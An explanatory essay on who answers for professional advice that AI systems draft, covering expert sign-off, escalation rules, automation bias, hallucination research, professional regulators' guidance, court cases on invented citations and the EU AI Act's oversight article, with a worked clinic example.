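# Who answers for professional advice that AI drafts: escalation to experts, sign-off and audit

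## What changes when a machine writes the first draft

AI systems now draft legal filings, prescription renewals, replies to patients and answers to religious questions. Professional rules generally still hold a qualified person accountable for the version the client reads, so organisations that use these systems put a doctor, a lawyer or a scholar somewhere in the process. This is called "human oversight" or keeping "a human in the loop", but both terms cover very different amounts of work. A doctor might rewrite a reply, glance at it before pressing "send", or check only one reply in fifty the week after.

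An *accredited expert* is someone whom a licensing body, court, employer or scholarly institution recognises as qualified to give the advice. A *draft* is advice that an AI system has written and nobody has yet approved for the person who asked. An expert gives *sign-off* by approving a draft and putting their name to it.

### Why advice needs someone behind it

Patients consult doctors because doctors know things they don't, which also makes it hard for patients to judge the advice they get. *Artificial Professional Advice*, a 2019 article on AI in medicine by the legal scholar Haupt, puts this gap in knowledge at the centre of the professional relationship and treats much of the surrounding law as a response to it. A licence signals in advance that the adviser has a certain level of knowledge. Because the patient places trust in the adviser, the adviser has a fiduciary duty to act with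 care and in the patient's interest. If the advice falls outside what the profession accepts and harm follows, the patient can sue for malpractice, and a disciplinary body can act against the licence. Lawyers and financial advisers have similar duties. A religious scholar may have no state licence, but recognition by a scholarly institution serves some of the same purposes.

Search engines put medical information within everyone's reach, but, as Haupt argues, someone still has to interpret it and fit it to the case. An AI draft is closer to what a professional would produce. It can address the patient by name, discuss her knee and her next appointment, and read as if a doctor had written it. Until an expert signs it, though, there is no licence, duty of care or disciplinary body behind it.

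Haupt also points out that a licence does not by itself qualify anyone to supervise software, and imagines a licensed physician who knows nothing about technology but has the job of supervising an AI system. Medical training prepares doctors to give good advice, which is a different skill from catching the one bad sentence in fluent advice they didn't write.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

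"The doctor is responsible" can mean that she did the work of reading the question, looking at the record, forming a view and writing the answer. It can also mean that she is able to explain the answer to the patient or to a court, that she or her employer or insurer pays if the answer does harm, or that her licence is at risk. The legal duty to compensate someone for harm is called *liability*. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a piece of advice and to bear the consequences if it was wrong.

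Nobody has much reason to keep these meanings apart when a doctor writes her own replies, but a drafting system separates them. The software writes most of the reply and the doctor checks it. She still has to explain the reply, although she did not choose its words and cannot inspect how the system arrived at them. Haupt reports the counter-argument that medicine has long used treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and that malpractice law has judged doctors by the custom of the profession, not by the depth of their explanations. That argument is fair for treatments but helps less with a letter, because a patient who asks "why did you tell me to fast for six hours?" ought to get an answer.

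Liability for damages is also separate from professional discipline. A software vendor may be able to pay damages, but it has no medical licence to lose. In England, NHS Resolution handles negligence claims for the health service, while the General Medical Council can strike a doctor off the register. Both have begun to see AI cases, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, and the General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors who misused AI.

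Doctors tend to say that they remain responsible for clinical decisions, as did most of the trainee general practitioners in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study from Germany. Some of the trainees also said that fluent, plausible AI answers could sway them, and three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of this. A doctor can therefore sincerely accept full responsibility while doing less of the judging than they think.

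### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. In pretraining, developers fit it to an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions usefully instead of just continuing them. The model learns grammar, tone and a great deal of subject matter this way, but it does not gain a separate step that checks whether a sentence is true.

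The result is called a *hallucination*, which OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement from a language model. In the paper behind that explainer, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

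Their explanation compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a pile that is half valid statements and half errors, and use the language model as the sorter: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

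Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. Both are small for a question like a birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones well and seldom misspells. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that a model gets wrong after pretraining should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

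A good part of what patients ask about can't be answered from general medical knowledge, because it depends on how one hospital or one surgeon does things. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India work on answers to questions about cataract surgery. One AI draft told patients to take no food for six hours before the operation, and a patient could not have told from the wording that this was longer than necessary. Six hours is sensible before a general anaesthetic, but surgeons usually do this operation under a local one, for which two hours is enough.

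Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune for the score end up with a model that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published in May, makes the same case.

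Some tests now penalise wrong answers and reward models for abstaining when unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does this with 6,000 hard questions on 42 subjects. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best index is 54 and the highest share of correct answers is 68%. That is fast progress, even allowing for changes in the test. The most accurate model still fails to answer about a third of the questions correctly, though they are much harder than everyday questions such as "can I swim next week?".

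Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so the problem is answering when uncertain. In practice, it matters whether a system can detect its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models produce a usable signal of their uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Detecting uncertainty is harder in free-form writing, such as a letter to a patient.

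### Automation bias

Experts do not reliably catch the errors in a machine's draft. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers first described in aviation. It leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls following wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt an error of omission.

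An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows that long experience is not enough to protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The size of the effect in ordinary practice may be quite different, because the AI was a fake, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

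The effect looks smaller with a language model, but it persists. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in using AI critically. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The course did not make physicians immune to the errors, but the trial cannot show how much it helped because everyone had taken it.

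Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice from any source. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

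An AI draft can improve the average reply and still make an expert less likely to correct a bad one. The closest evidence to a doctor working through a stack of drafts comes from eye surgeons in India. Sharma and colleagues had them answer 144 questions from scratch, by editing an AI draft, and by instructing the AI to revise its draft. When the surgeons could edit directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One would have told the patient to wait two weeks before a head bath, but he kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Yet the answers that began as drafts were better. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited ones and five of those revised by instruction.

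Checking a draft can work very well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to catch than other mistakes, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Where the expert's judgement comes in

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients a day, and 50 of them are wrong. "Wrong" means that a competent clinician with the patient's record open would not send the reply unchanged, because it says something false or leaves out something that matters. The 5% error rate is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody at the clinic knows in advance which 50 replies are wrong, and they read as well as the rest.

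The clinic can have an expert check every draft before the patient receives it. This is *review before release*, which *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends for patient messages. The expert judges every reply, but only after a draft exists. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) gives an example in which a physician cut a 103-word draft about a sore elbow to 59 words. The draft came with a ready-made line below it saying that a named person had reviewed and edited the message.

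Clinicians in live pilots seem to have edited much more than the eye surgeons did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that, in the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. One likely reason is that real messages come from patients with particular histories, while the surgeons were answering general questions. The time savings were inconsistent. In one live study, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. At the eye surgeons' average of 28 seconds a draft, one doctor at the invented clinic would need almost eight hours a day to get through the thousand drafts. All 50 wrong drafts would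 be among those she read, about one in every twenty.

Or the system can answer patients directly and pass some cases to an expert to decide. This is called *escalation*, and the condition that triggers it is the *escalation rule*. The trigger can be a fixed category such as chest pain, a confidence score below some threshold, or a request from the patient. Expert judgement goes into writing the rule and deciding the cases it picks out, but no expert checks the other answers before the system sends them. This can be acceptable for a narrow task. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an autonomous system for detecting eye disease met the US regulator's targets with no specialist re-reading the images at the point of care. It found 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. The rule is much harder to write for messages to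 a clinic, because they can be about anything. Sharma and colleagues suggest a middle layer, in which nurses or patient counsellors check the AI's answers and send only the risky or unclear ones to a doctor.

Under *review after release*, the AI answers everyone and experts later read a sample of the replies. Their judgement can improve future replies and prompt a correction to a patient whose bad reply is in the sample, but it cannot stop any of today's 50 replies from going out, and patients may already have acted on some of them. A clinic can also mix the arrangements, for instance by holding every reply about medication for a doctor, escalating chest pain at once and sampling the rest.

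## Establishing who answers for the advice

Whichever arrangement an organisation picks, somebody has to answer for the advice, and it is much better to decide who before the system sends its first reply than after a complaint. Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing rules on competence and supervising juniors to AI rather than writing new ones, so a professional who uses an AI draft answers for it much as if they had written it. The professions differ more in how much checking they expect and in who else answers when the checking fails.

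### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adopt in their own versions. *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies those rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, protect their clients' confidences, and check the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest, so she can answer for summaries she has checked only by sample.

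The State Bar of California asks for more in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaces a 2023 version and, at the request of the state's supreme court, covers *agentic AI*. Such systems can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one, for example to revise a pleading several times or take down a new client's details. The guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". They may not let an AI system file documents or communicate with a court on their behalf, or give legal advice without "meaningful" supervision and review by a lawyer. The State Bar does not define "meaningful", but a firm that let a chatbot answer clients' legal questions directly and passed only the doubtful ones to a lawyer would probably not meet the requirement.

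The State Bar of California treats keeping control of strategy as part of a lawyer's competence, along with removing invented cases. A brief can cite only real cases and still pursue an argument that no lawyer chose. The more a system can do on its own, the more oversight the lawyer has to provide, and she has to reassess the system periodically because updates can change how it behaves.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, divide responsibility by role, with separate guidelines for firms and managers, direct supervisors, subordinate lawyers, the supervision of "nonlawyers, vendors, and automated systems", and AI that can act. They are guidance and do not amend New York's rules of professional conduct, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* points out.

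New York's guidelines also affect who pays for checking AI output. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le barreau de New York interdit de facturer le temps économisé* (2026), a lawyer who bills by the hour and uses AI to finish a 200-minute task in 20 minutes can charge for only 20. But the lawyer can bill for time spent reviewing, verifying and correcting the output, so the firm doesn't lose money by checking properly. Flat fees must be reasonable, but a firm doesn't have to lower them just because it works more efficiently, so a firm that charges a flat fee earns more per hour the less it checks.

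Courts and legislatures have also added rules. Since 1 June 2026, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) has allowed lawyers to prepare court papers with AI without disclosing it, but they must review the papers carefully. California will require disclosure from 1 January 2027 under a new statute, Senate Bill 574, which also provides that lawyers "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) notes that the statute does not define this phrase. The statute also requires "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material, without defining them. California's courts will have to decide whether a lawyer who spends two minutes approving a brief that AI wrote has delegated the practice of law.

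In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms. It published the warning notice *Misuse of AI* on 17 August 2026, and solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action. The SRA reasons that AI has no legal personality, so the people who use it remain accountable for the work, however they prepared it. The SRA sets the standard that firms must meet and leaves each firm to design its own checks.

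The SRA is more specific about court documents. Solicitors should be assured that every case they name is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances the argument they are making. Searching a legal database shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the judgment to know whether the case advances the argument, which takes much longer.

These rules are still changing. The Florida Bar's governors have proposed guidelines on agentic AI (Cruz, 2026, *Florida Bar Considering New Agentic AI Guidelines*). A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework written into the ABA's model rules (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*).

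### Doctors

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. If she follows a recommendation, she should be prepared to give a reason for the treatment other than that the software suggested it. The federation advises the boards and cannot discipline anyone itself.

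The UK's General Medical Council applies its general standards to work done with AI. Its core guidance, *Good medical practice* (2024), requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence and to be able to justify their decisions. These requirements apply to a doctor who signs a draft about a drug she doesn't know well, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

These rules make clear who answers for the advice, but they place nearly all the responsibility on one person. The General Medical Council disciplines doctors, not hospitals or software companies. Suppose a hospital buys a drafting system and gives its doctors half a minute for each message. If a bad reply gets through, the council can act against the doctor who approved it, even though other people chose the software and set the time limit. A doctor in that position has good reason to ask in writing, before the system starts,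 for more time per message.

### Engineers

US states require a licensed engineer's seal on many plans that affect public safety. Engineers may seal only work over which they had *responsible charge*, which state laws commonly define as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion. Under the NSPE's definition, an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them does not have responsible charge.

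This is a stricter test than anything in the medical or legal guidance. Most regulators would accept a doctor signing an AI draft that she first saw when it was finished, if she checked it properly and corrected it. An engineer who worked the same way would fail this test, because she would have only reviewed the design she was sealing. She can still use AI, but she has to make or direct the engineering decisions herself as the design develops.

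NSPE's ethics board applied the rule in its Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer used AI to draft a groundwater contaminant report and a set of design documents for the same client. He checked the report's key facts against journal articles, but gave the design documents only a high-level review before sealing them. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board did not object to AI drafting as such. It accepted that the engineer had reviewed the report thoroughly, but faulted him for putting the client's information into an open AI tool. It also found that he had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design documents.

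Case 24-02 is an ethics opinion on a set of facts, not a decision about anyone's licence. It is unclear how strictly state boards will interpret "responsible charge" when an engineer has written detailed instructions for an AI system. Still, the rule is useful to any profession because it focuses on what the expert decided before the draft existed.

### How courts and tribunals enforce the rules

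Most of the public cases come from law and involve citations to court decisions that don't exist, probably because such errors are easy to prove. Opposing counsel can look up the decision, find nothing and tell the judge. A letter to a patient has no opposing counsel to check it, and a database search won't reveal a missing warning. Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) mentions a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI hallucinations. The catalogue shows that invented citations are common, but we can't learn much from it about how often AI-drafted advice is wrong.

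The leading English judgment, from June 2025, deals with two cases together. In one of them, *Ayinde*, a homelessness claim against the London borough of Haringey, the barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre that had instructed her did not produce them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. The barrister denied using AI, but the Divisional Court concluded that she had either used it without checking or deliberately included false citations. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

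In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases that the claimant's side cited did not exist. The claimant had done the legal research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* reports that the court called this a "lamentable failure" to check the accuracy of material put before it. Although the mistake started with the claimant, the solicitor was responsible for checking the research, and he too faced a referral to the SRA.

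The court said that when a lawyer puts false citations before it, a referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate, whether AI or something else caused the error. It based this on the lawyer's duty to the court. The High Court restated lawyers' responsibilities for unchecked hallucinations in *Cork v Smith* [2026] EWHC 1199 (Ch), which the SRA cites in its notice. In *BCP v A Mother*, also from 2026, a court found that an unregistered barrister had unintentionally misled it with AI hallucinations.

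Courts are more lenient with people who represent themselves than with professionals who make the same error, because professionals have accepted a duty to check. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, two people representing themselves relied on a fabricated authority. The High Court considered contempt but was not satisfied to the criminal standard that they knew the authority was fake, according to Solicitors Journal.

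*SRA v Kumar*, the first case in which England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal dealt directly with AI, is harder to interpret. The SRA brought proceedings against Mr Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, after a criminal conviction. It added further allegations because his formal replies contained misleading quotations and inaccuracies, which he said came from AI. He repeated them after the SRA pointed them out. The tribunal found a lack of integrity and struck him off the Register of Foreign Lawyers, although the SRA had not alleged dishonesty. A commentary on Mondaq expresses doubt that he would have received the same sanction without the conviction. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI errors alone will end a career. It more strongly suggests that repeating an error after someone has pointed it out makes matters much worse.

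A lawyer's explanation of an AI error can also contribute to a disciplinary referral. The ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the US Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed it had referred two of the department's lawyers for possible professional discipline. The concerns included giving confidential documents to a public AI platform and making misleading statements to a judge about how AI-generated errors had got into a filing. The lawyers, whom the report does not name, were referred to a misconduct unit that can make recommendations to state bar authorities. Neither had been sanctioned at that point.

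The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. That is a small number for a whole profession, but people can only report misuse they notice.

### Supervisors, firms and compliance officers

The person who signs is rarely the only one with a duty. In *Cassata v Macrina* the court sanctioned the junior, the supervisor and the firm. Under English rules, a solicitor who supervises others also stays accountable for the work done through them, so the SRA warns that supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Supervisors must also make sure that the people they manage are competent to do the job, which arguably includes being able to tell a correct AI answer from one that is only plausible.

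The firm needs effective systems for supervising client work, and it remains accountable for work done through people it employs or contracts with. It cannot pass this duty to a software supplier by contract, though the contract may settle who pays compensation. The firm's managers are jointly and severally responsible, so the regulator can hold any one of them responsible for the whole. Each firm also has a *compliance officer for legal practice*, who must take all reasonable steps to see that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision. According to Solicitors Journal, the SRA expects this officer to answer for compliance when a firm introduces new technology, with oversight from the board.

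Firms must also have at least one supervisor with three years' practice as a lawyer. That is a sensible minimum, but experience doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will catch a machine's errors, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed. The SRA expanded its supervision guidance in June 2026 to cover AI, according to the New Law Journal.

California is moving in the same direction. Benesch explains that under Senate Bill 574 a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' sanctionable violations, and Dechert adds that the statute protects represented clients from having to pay the monetary sanctions. The State Bar of California tells subordinate lawyers to judge for themselves whether a use of AI would breach their own duties, and not to use it that way even if a supervisor directs them to. That is hard for a first-year lawyer to do, so firms have good reason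 to give juniors someone other than their supervisor to ask.

A firm that has done this work should keep a record of it. According to Solicitors Journal, documented approvals, risk assessments and training logs may influence whether the firm appears to have acted reasonably if a claim follows. But extensive policies won't help much if the records show that the firm knew what checking was needed and gave nobody the time to do it.

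### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Professional rules bind people and firms, and the European Union's AI Act also regulates the AI systems themselves. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

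Article 14 names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors still lowered the scores of the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

Many drafting systems fall outside the article. A system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also count if it serves a use listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. The list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a solicitor write a brief or AI that gives religious advice. A tool that drafts replies to patients would be covered if it triaged emergencies, or if its medical purpose made it a device that needs independent assessment. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do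 preparatory work for a human assessment, so we can expect some vendors to describe their drafts as preparatory.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even after those dates, the clinic will still have to identify the doctor who answers for a particular letter, because Article 14 does not do so.

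### Naming the person before launch

The hypothetical clinic with 1,000 drafts a day could begin by reading a few weeks of real messages and sorting them by what could go wrong and what qualification the answer needs. "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" and "Where do I park?" arrive in the same inbox, but different people should be responsible for the answers.

For each type, the clinic writes down one person and a deputy. It should be a person's name, because a job title can fall vacant and a team cannot explain a decision to a patient. The list might look like this:

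| Type of message | What happens to the draft | Who answers for it | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | A doctor checks every draft before release | Dr Rao | Dr Ellis |
| Preparing for surgery | A surgeon checks every draft before release | Mr Osei | Ms Lind |
| Chest pain | The system escalates at once | The duty doctor named on that day's rota | The second doctor on the rota |
| Minor ailments | The system replies directly, and doctors read a sample later | Dr Ellis, who approved this rule | Dr Rao |
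| Parking and opening hours | The system replies directly | Ms Novak, practice manager | Her assistant |

The row for minor ailments is harder to fill in because no expert signs the individual replies. Dr Ellis doesn't check each reply, so she answers instead for the decision to send them unread. She should be able to say what evidence persuaded her that this was safe. If no doctor is willing to be named in that row, the clinic should go back to checking those replies before release.

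Next, the clinic asks whether each person can do the work assigned to them in the table. Suppose that 300 of the day's drafts are about medication. Dr Rao needs two hours and 20 minutes a day to check them at the eye surgeons' pace of 28 seconds a draft. If her timetable gives her 45 minutes, she will approve most of them without reading them properly, and her name in the table will mean very little. She also needs the patient's record in front of her, and the power to change the wording or stop the system from drafting medication replies without having to persuade the IT department first.

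Each person then accepts the role in writing. The wording is specific, such as "Dr Rao checks and approves every medication reply before release", because "Dr Rao has clinical oversight of the AI" could mean almost anything. The clinic also names the person who supervises Dr Rao and the manager who answers for the whole arrangement, including the time she gets for this work. It goes through the table again whenever the supplier changes the model or the clinic adds a type of message. Monitoring the replies after launch is a separate job and also needs a named person.

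Before launch, a clinic can run a simple test of whether everyone agrees on who answers for the advice. It shows 20 drafts of different types separately to a doctor, a nurse, a receptionist and the software supplier, and asks each of them who answers for each draft. If they give different names, or if anyone replies "the clinician" without saying which one, the clinic isn't ready.

Suppose the clinic skips all this and names nobody. The supplier's contract makes the clinic responsible for clinical content. The clinic's policy refers to "the responsible clinician", which each doctor takes to mean whoever saw the patient last. A draft tells a cataract patient to fast for six hours. A nurse suspects this is too long, but she doesn't know whom to ask and assumes a surgeon has approved the wording, so she lets it go. Something similar happened in *Al-Haroun*, where the solicitor trusted the client,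 who had trusted the AI. After a complaint, the investigation will probably start with the doctor named at the bottom of the letter, who may never have seen it.

Making everybody responsible for checking a draft can be worse than making one person responsible, because each may rely on the others. If five doctors share an inbox, it can easily happen that none of them reads the drafts carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dr Rao catches 80% of the wrong medication drafts when working alone and knowing that nobody else will look. If Dr Ellis checks them as carefully, and the two doctors' misses are independent, together they should catch 96%, since both miss only 20% of 20%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their catch rates fall to 50%, together they catch only 75%. In practice, two people reading the same fluent draft will often miss the same error, so a second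 reader is likely to help less than these calculations suggest.

Holding a law firm's managers jointly responsible works well for a regulator after something has gone wrong, because no manager can shift the blame to another, but it doesn't settle who should read which drafts day to day. A clinic can have two readers, as long as one of them answers for the reply and checks it as if no one else would.

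## Deciding which drafts go to an expert

Dr Ellis has agreed to answer for the hypothetical clinic's replies about minor ailments, most of which no doctor reads before the patient does. She relies on the escalation rule to pick out the drafts that need a doctor's decision. A *missed escalation* is a wrong draft that the system did not send to an expert. An *unnecessary escalation* is a draft that went to an expert although it was right and safe to release. *Escalation recall* is the share of wrong drafts that the system escalates, and *escalation precision* is the share of escalated drafts that are wrong. A clinic can get perfect recall by escalating everything, but if 50 of its 1,000 drafts were wrong, its precision would be 5%.

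### Fixed categories

The simplest rule is a list of cases that always go to a person, some of which the law sets. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). It forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans and recommendations without their review and approval. It also bars them from letting AI detect emotions or hold any therapeutic communication with clients, which the act defines to include reassuring someone in distress. A therapy practice in Illinois therefore can't have a chatbot answer clients' easy therapeutic questions and escalate only the hard ones. AI may still handle appointments and draft messages about logistics. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

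The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials, and its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. Whether the act covers a message about grief could depend on whether a counsellor or a chaplain answers it, so an organisation that employs both has to sort messages by who replies as well as by topic.

California has a narrower rule for health insurers. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or modify a request on those grounds, but other staff at the insurer can approve one. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But the statute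 also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, so an insurer that wants software to approve requests on its own should take legal advice. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) reports that California enacted the bill on 28 September 2024. It has applied since January 2025.

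The clinic adds its own entries, including high-stakes topics such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts, pregnancy and doses for small children. Other entries cover missing facts. For example, if a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen and her record has no recent kidney test, the system should ask her about kidney disease and escalate if her answer doesn't settle the matter. The last entry is a request for a human, which the system should grant without trying to talk the patient out of it. Such requests won't catch many errors, because a patient who can't tell that a reply is wrong has no reason to ask.

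A list of triggers works however confident the system is, and anyone can test it by sending in a message about chest pain. It can also cover cases where a confidence score means little. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. A doctor can reasonably put the chance of a bacterial infection at 70%, but a percentage can't determine whether to ask this patient about her home life or what to write in a record that someone else might read. A clinic can still add an entry for patients like her, such as "four visits in three months with no diagnosis", and send their messages to a doctor who knows them. Delacroix and colleagues want professionals to develop such triggers together and keep revising them, because software designers cannot settle them in advance.

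Lists miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't think of. A patient having a heart attack may write that his arm feels heavy and he can't stop sweating, without mentioning his chest. The draft that told cataract patients to fast for six hours was about routine preparation, which few people would put on a list of dangerous topics. Lists also escalate too much. A rule that matches the word "chest" will escalate a question about last winter's chest infection.

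### The threshold rule

A list treats all drafts on a topic alike, whereas a confidence threshold selects drafts by the chance *p* that each one is wrong. Let *L* be the harm a wrong draft does if it goes out, *c* the cost of a review, and *q* the share of wrong drafts that an expert corrects.

If the clinic sends the draft unread, the expected harm is *pL*. If it escalates the draft, it pays *c* for certain, and an error still gets past the expert with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Escalating is cheaper when

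c + p(1 − q)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves c < pqL, so the clinic should escalate when

p > c/(qL)

Suppose a review costs $20, a wrong reply does $2,000 of harm on average, and experts correct 60% of the wrong drafts they see. A review is then worth its cost if the chance that the draft is wrong is above 20/(0.6 × 2,000), or about 1.7%. If experts correct 90%, this threshold falls to 1.1% because each review prevents more harm on average.

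These thresholds are low. One in twenty of the clinic's drafts is wrong, so a system that couldn't tell good drafts from bad would give every draft a *p* of 5%, and all thousand would go to a doctor. The clinic saves review time only if it can identify drafts that are much less likely than average to be wrong.

The harm also varies a lot by topic. If a wrong answer about parking does $20 of harm, the threshold is above 100%, so review is never worth its cost. For a medication error that does $20,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.17%. Hardly any system can show that a draft's risk of error is that low, so the clinic may as well put medication on the fixed list.

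*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the rule for the case where the human is always right. The system should then act only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − c/L, which is 99% with the clinic's figures. The paper also proves that the more a system consistently over- or underestimates its accuracy, the more it costs.

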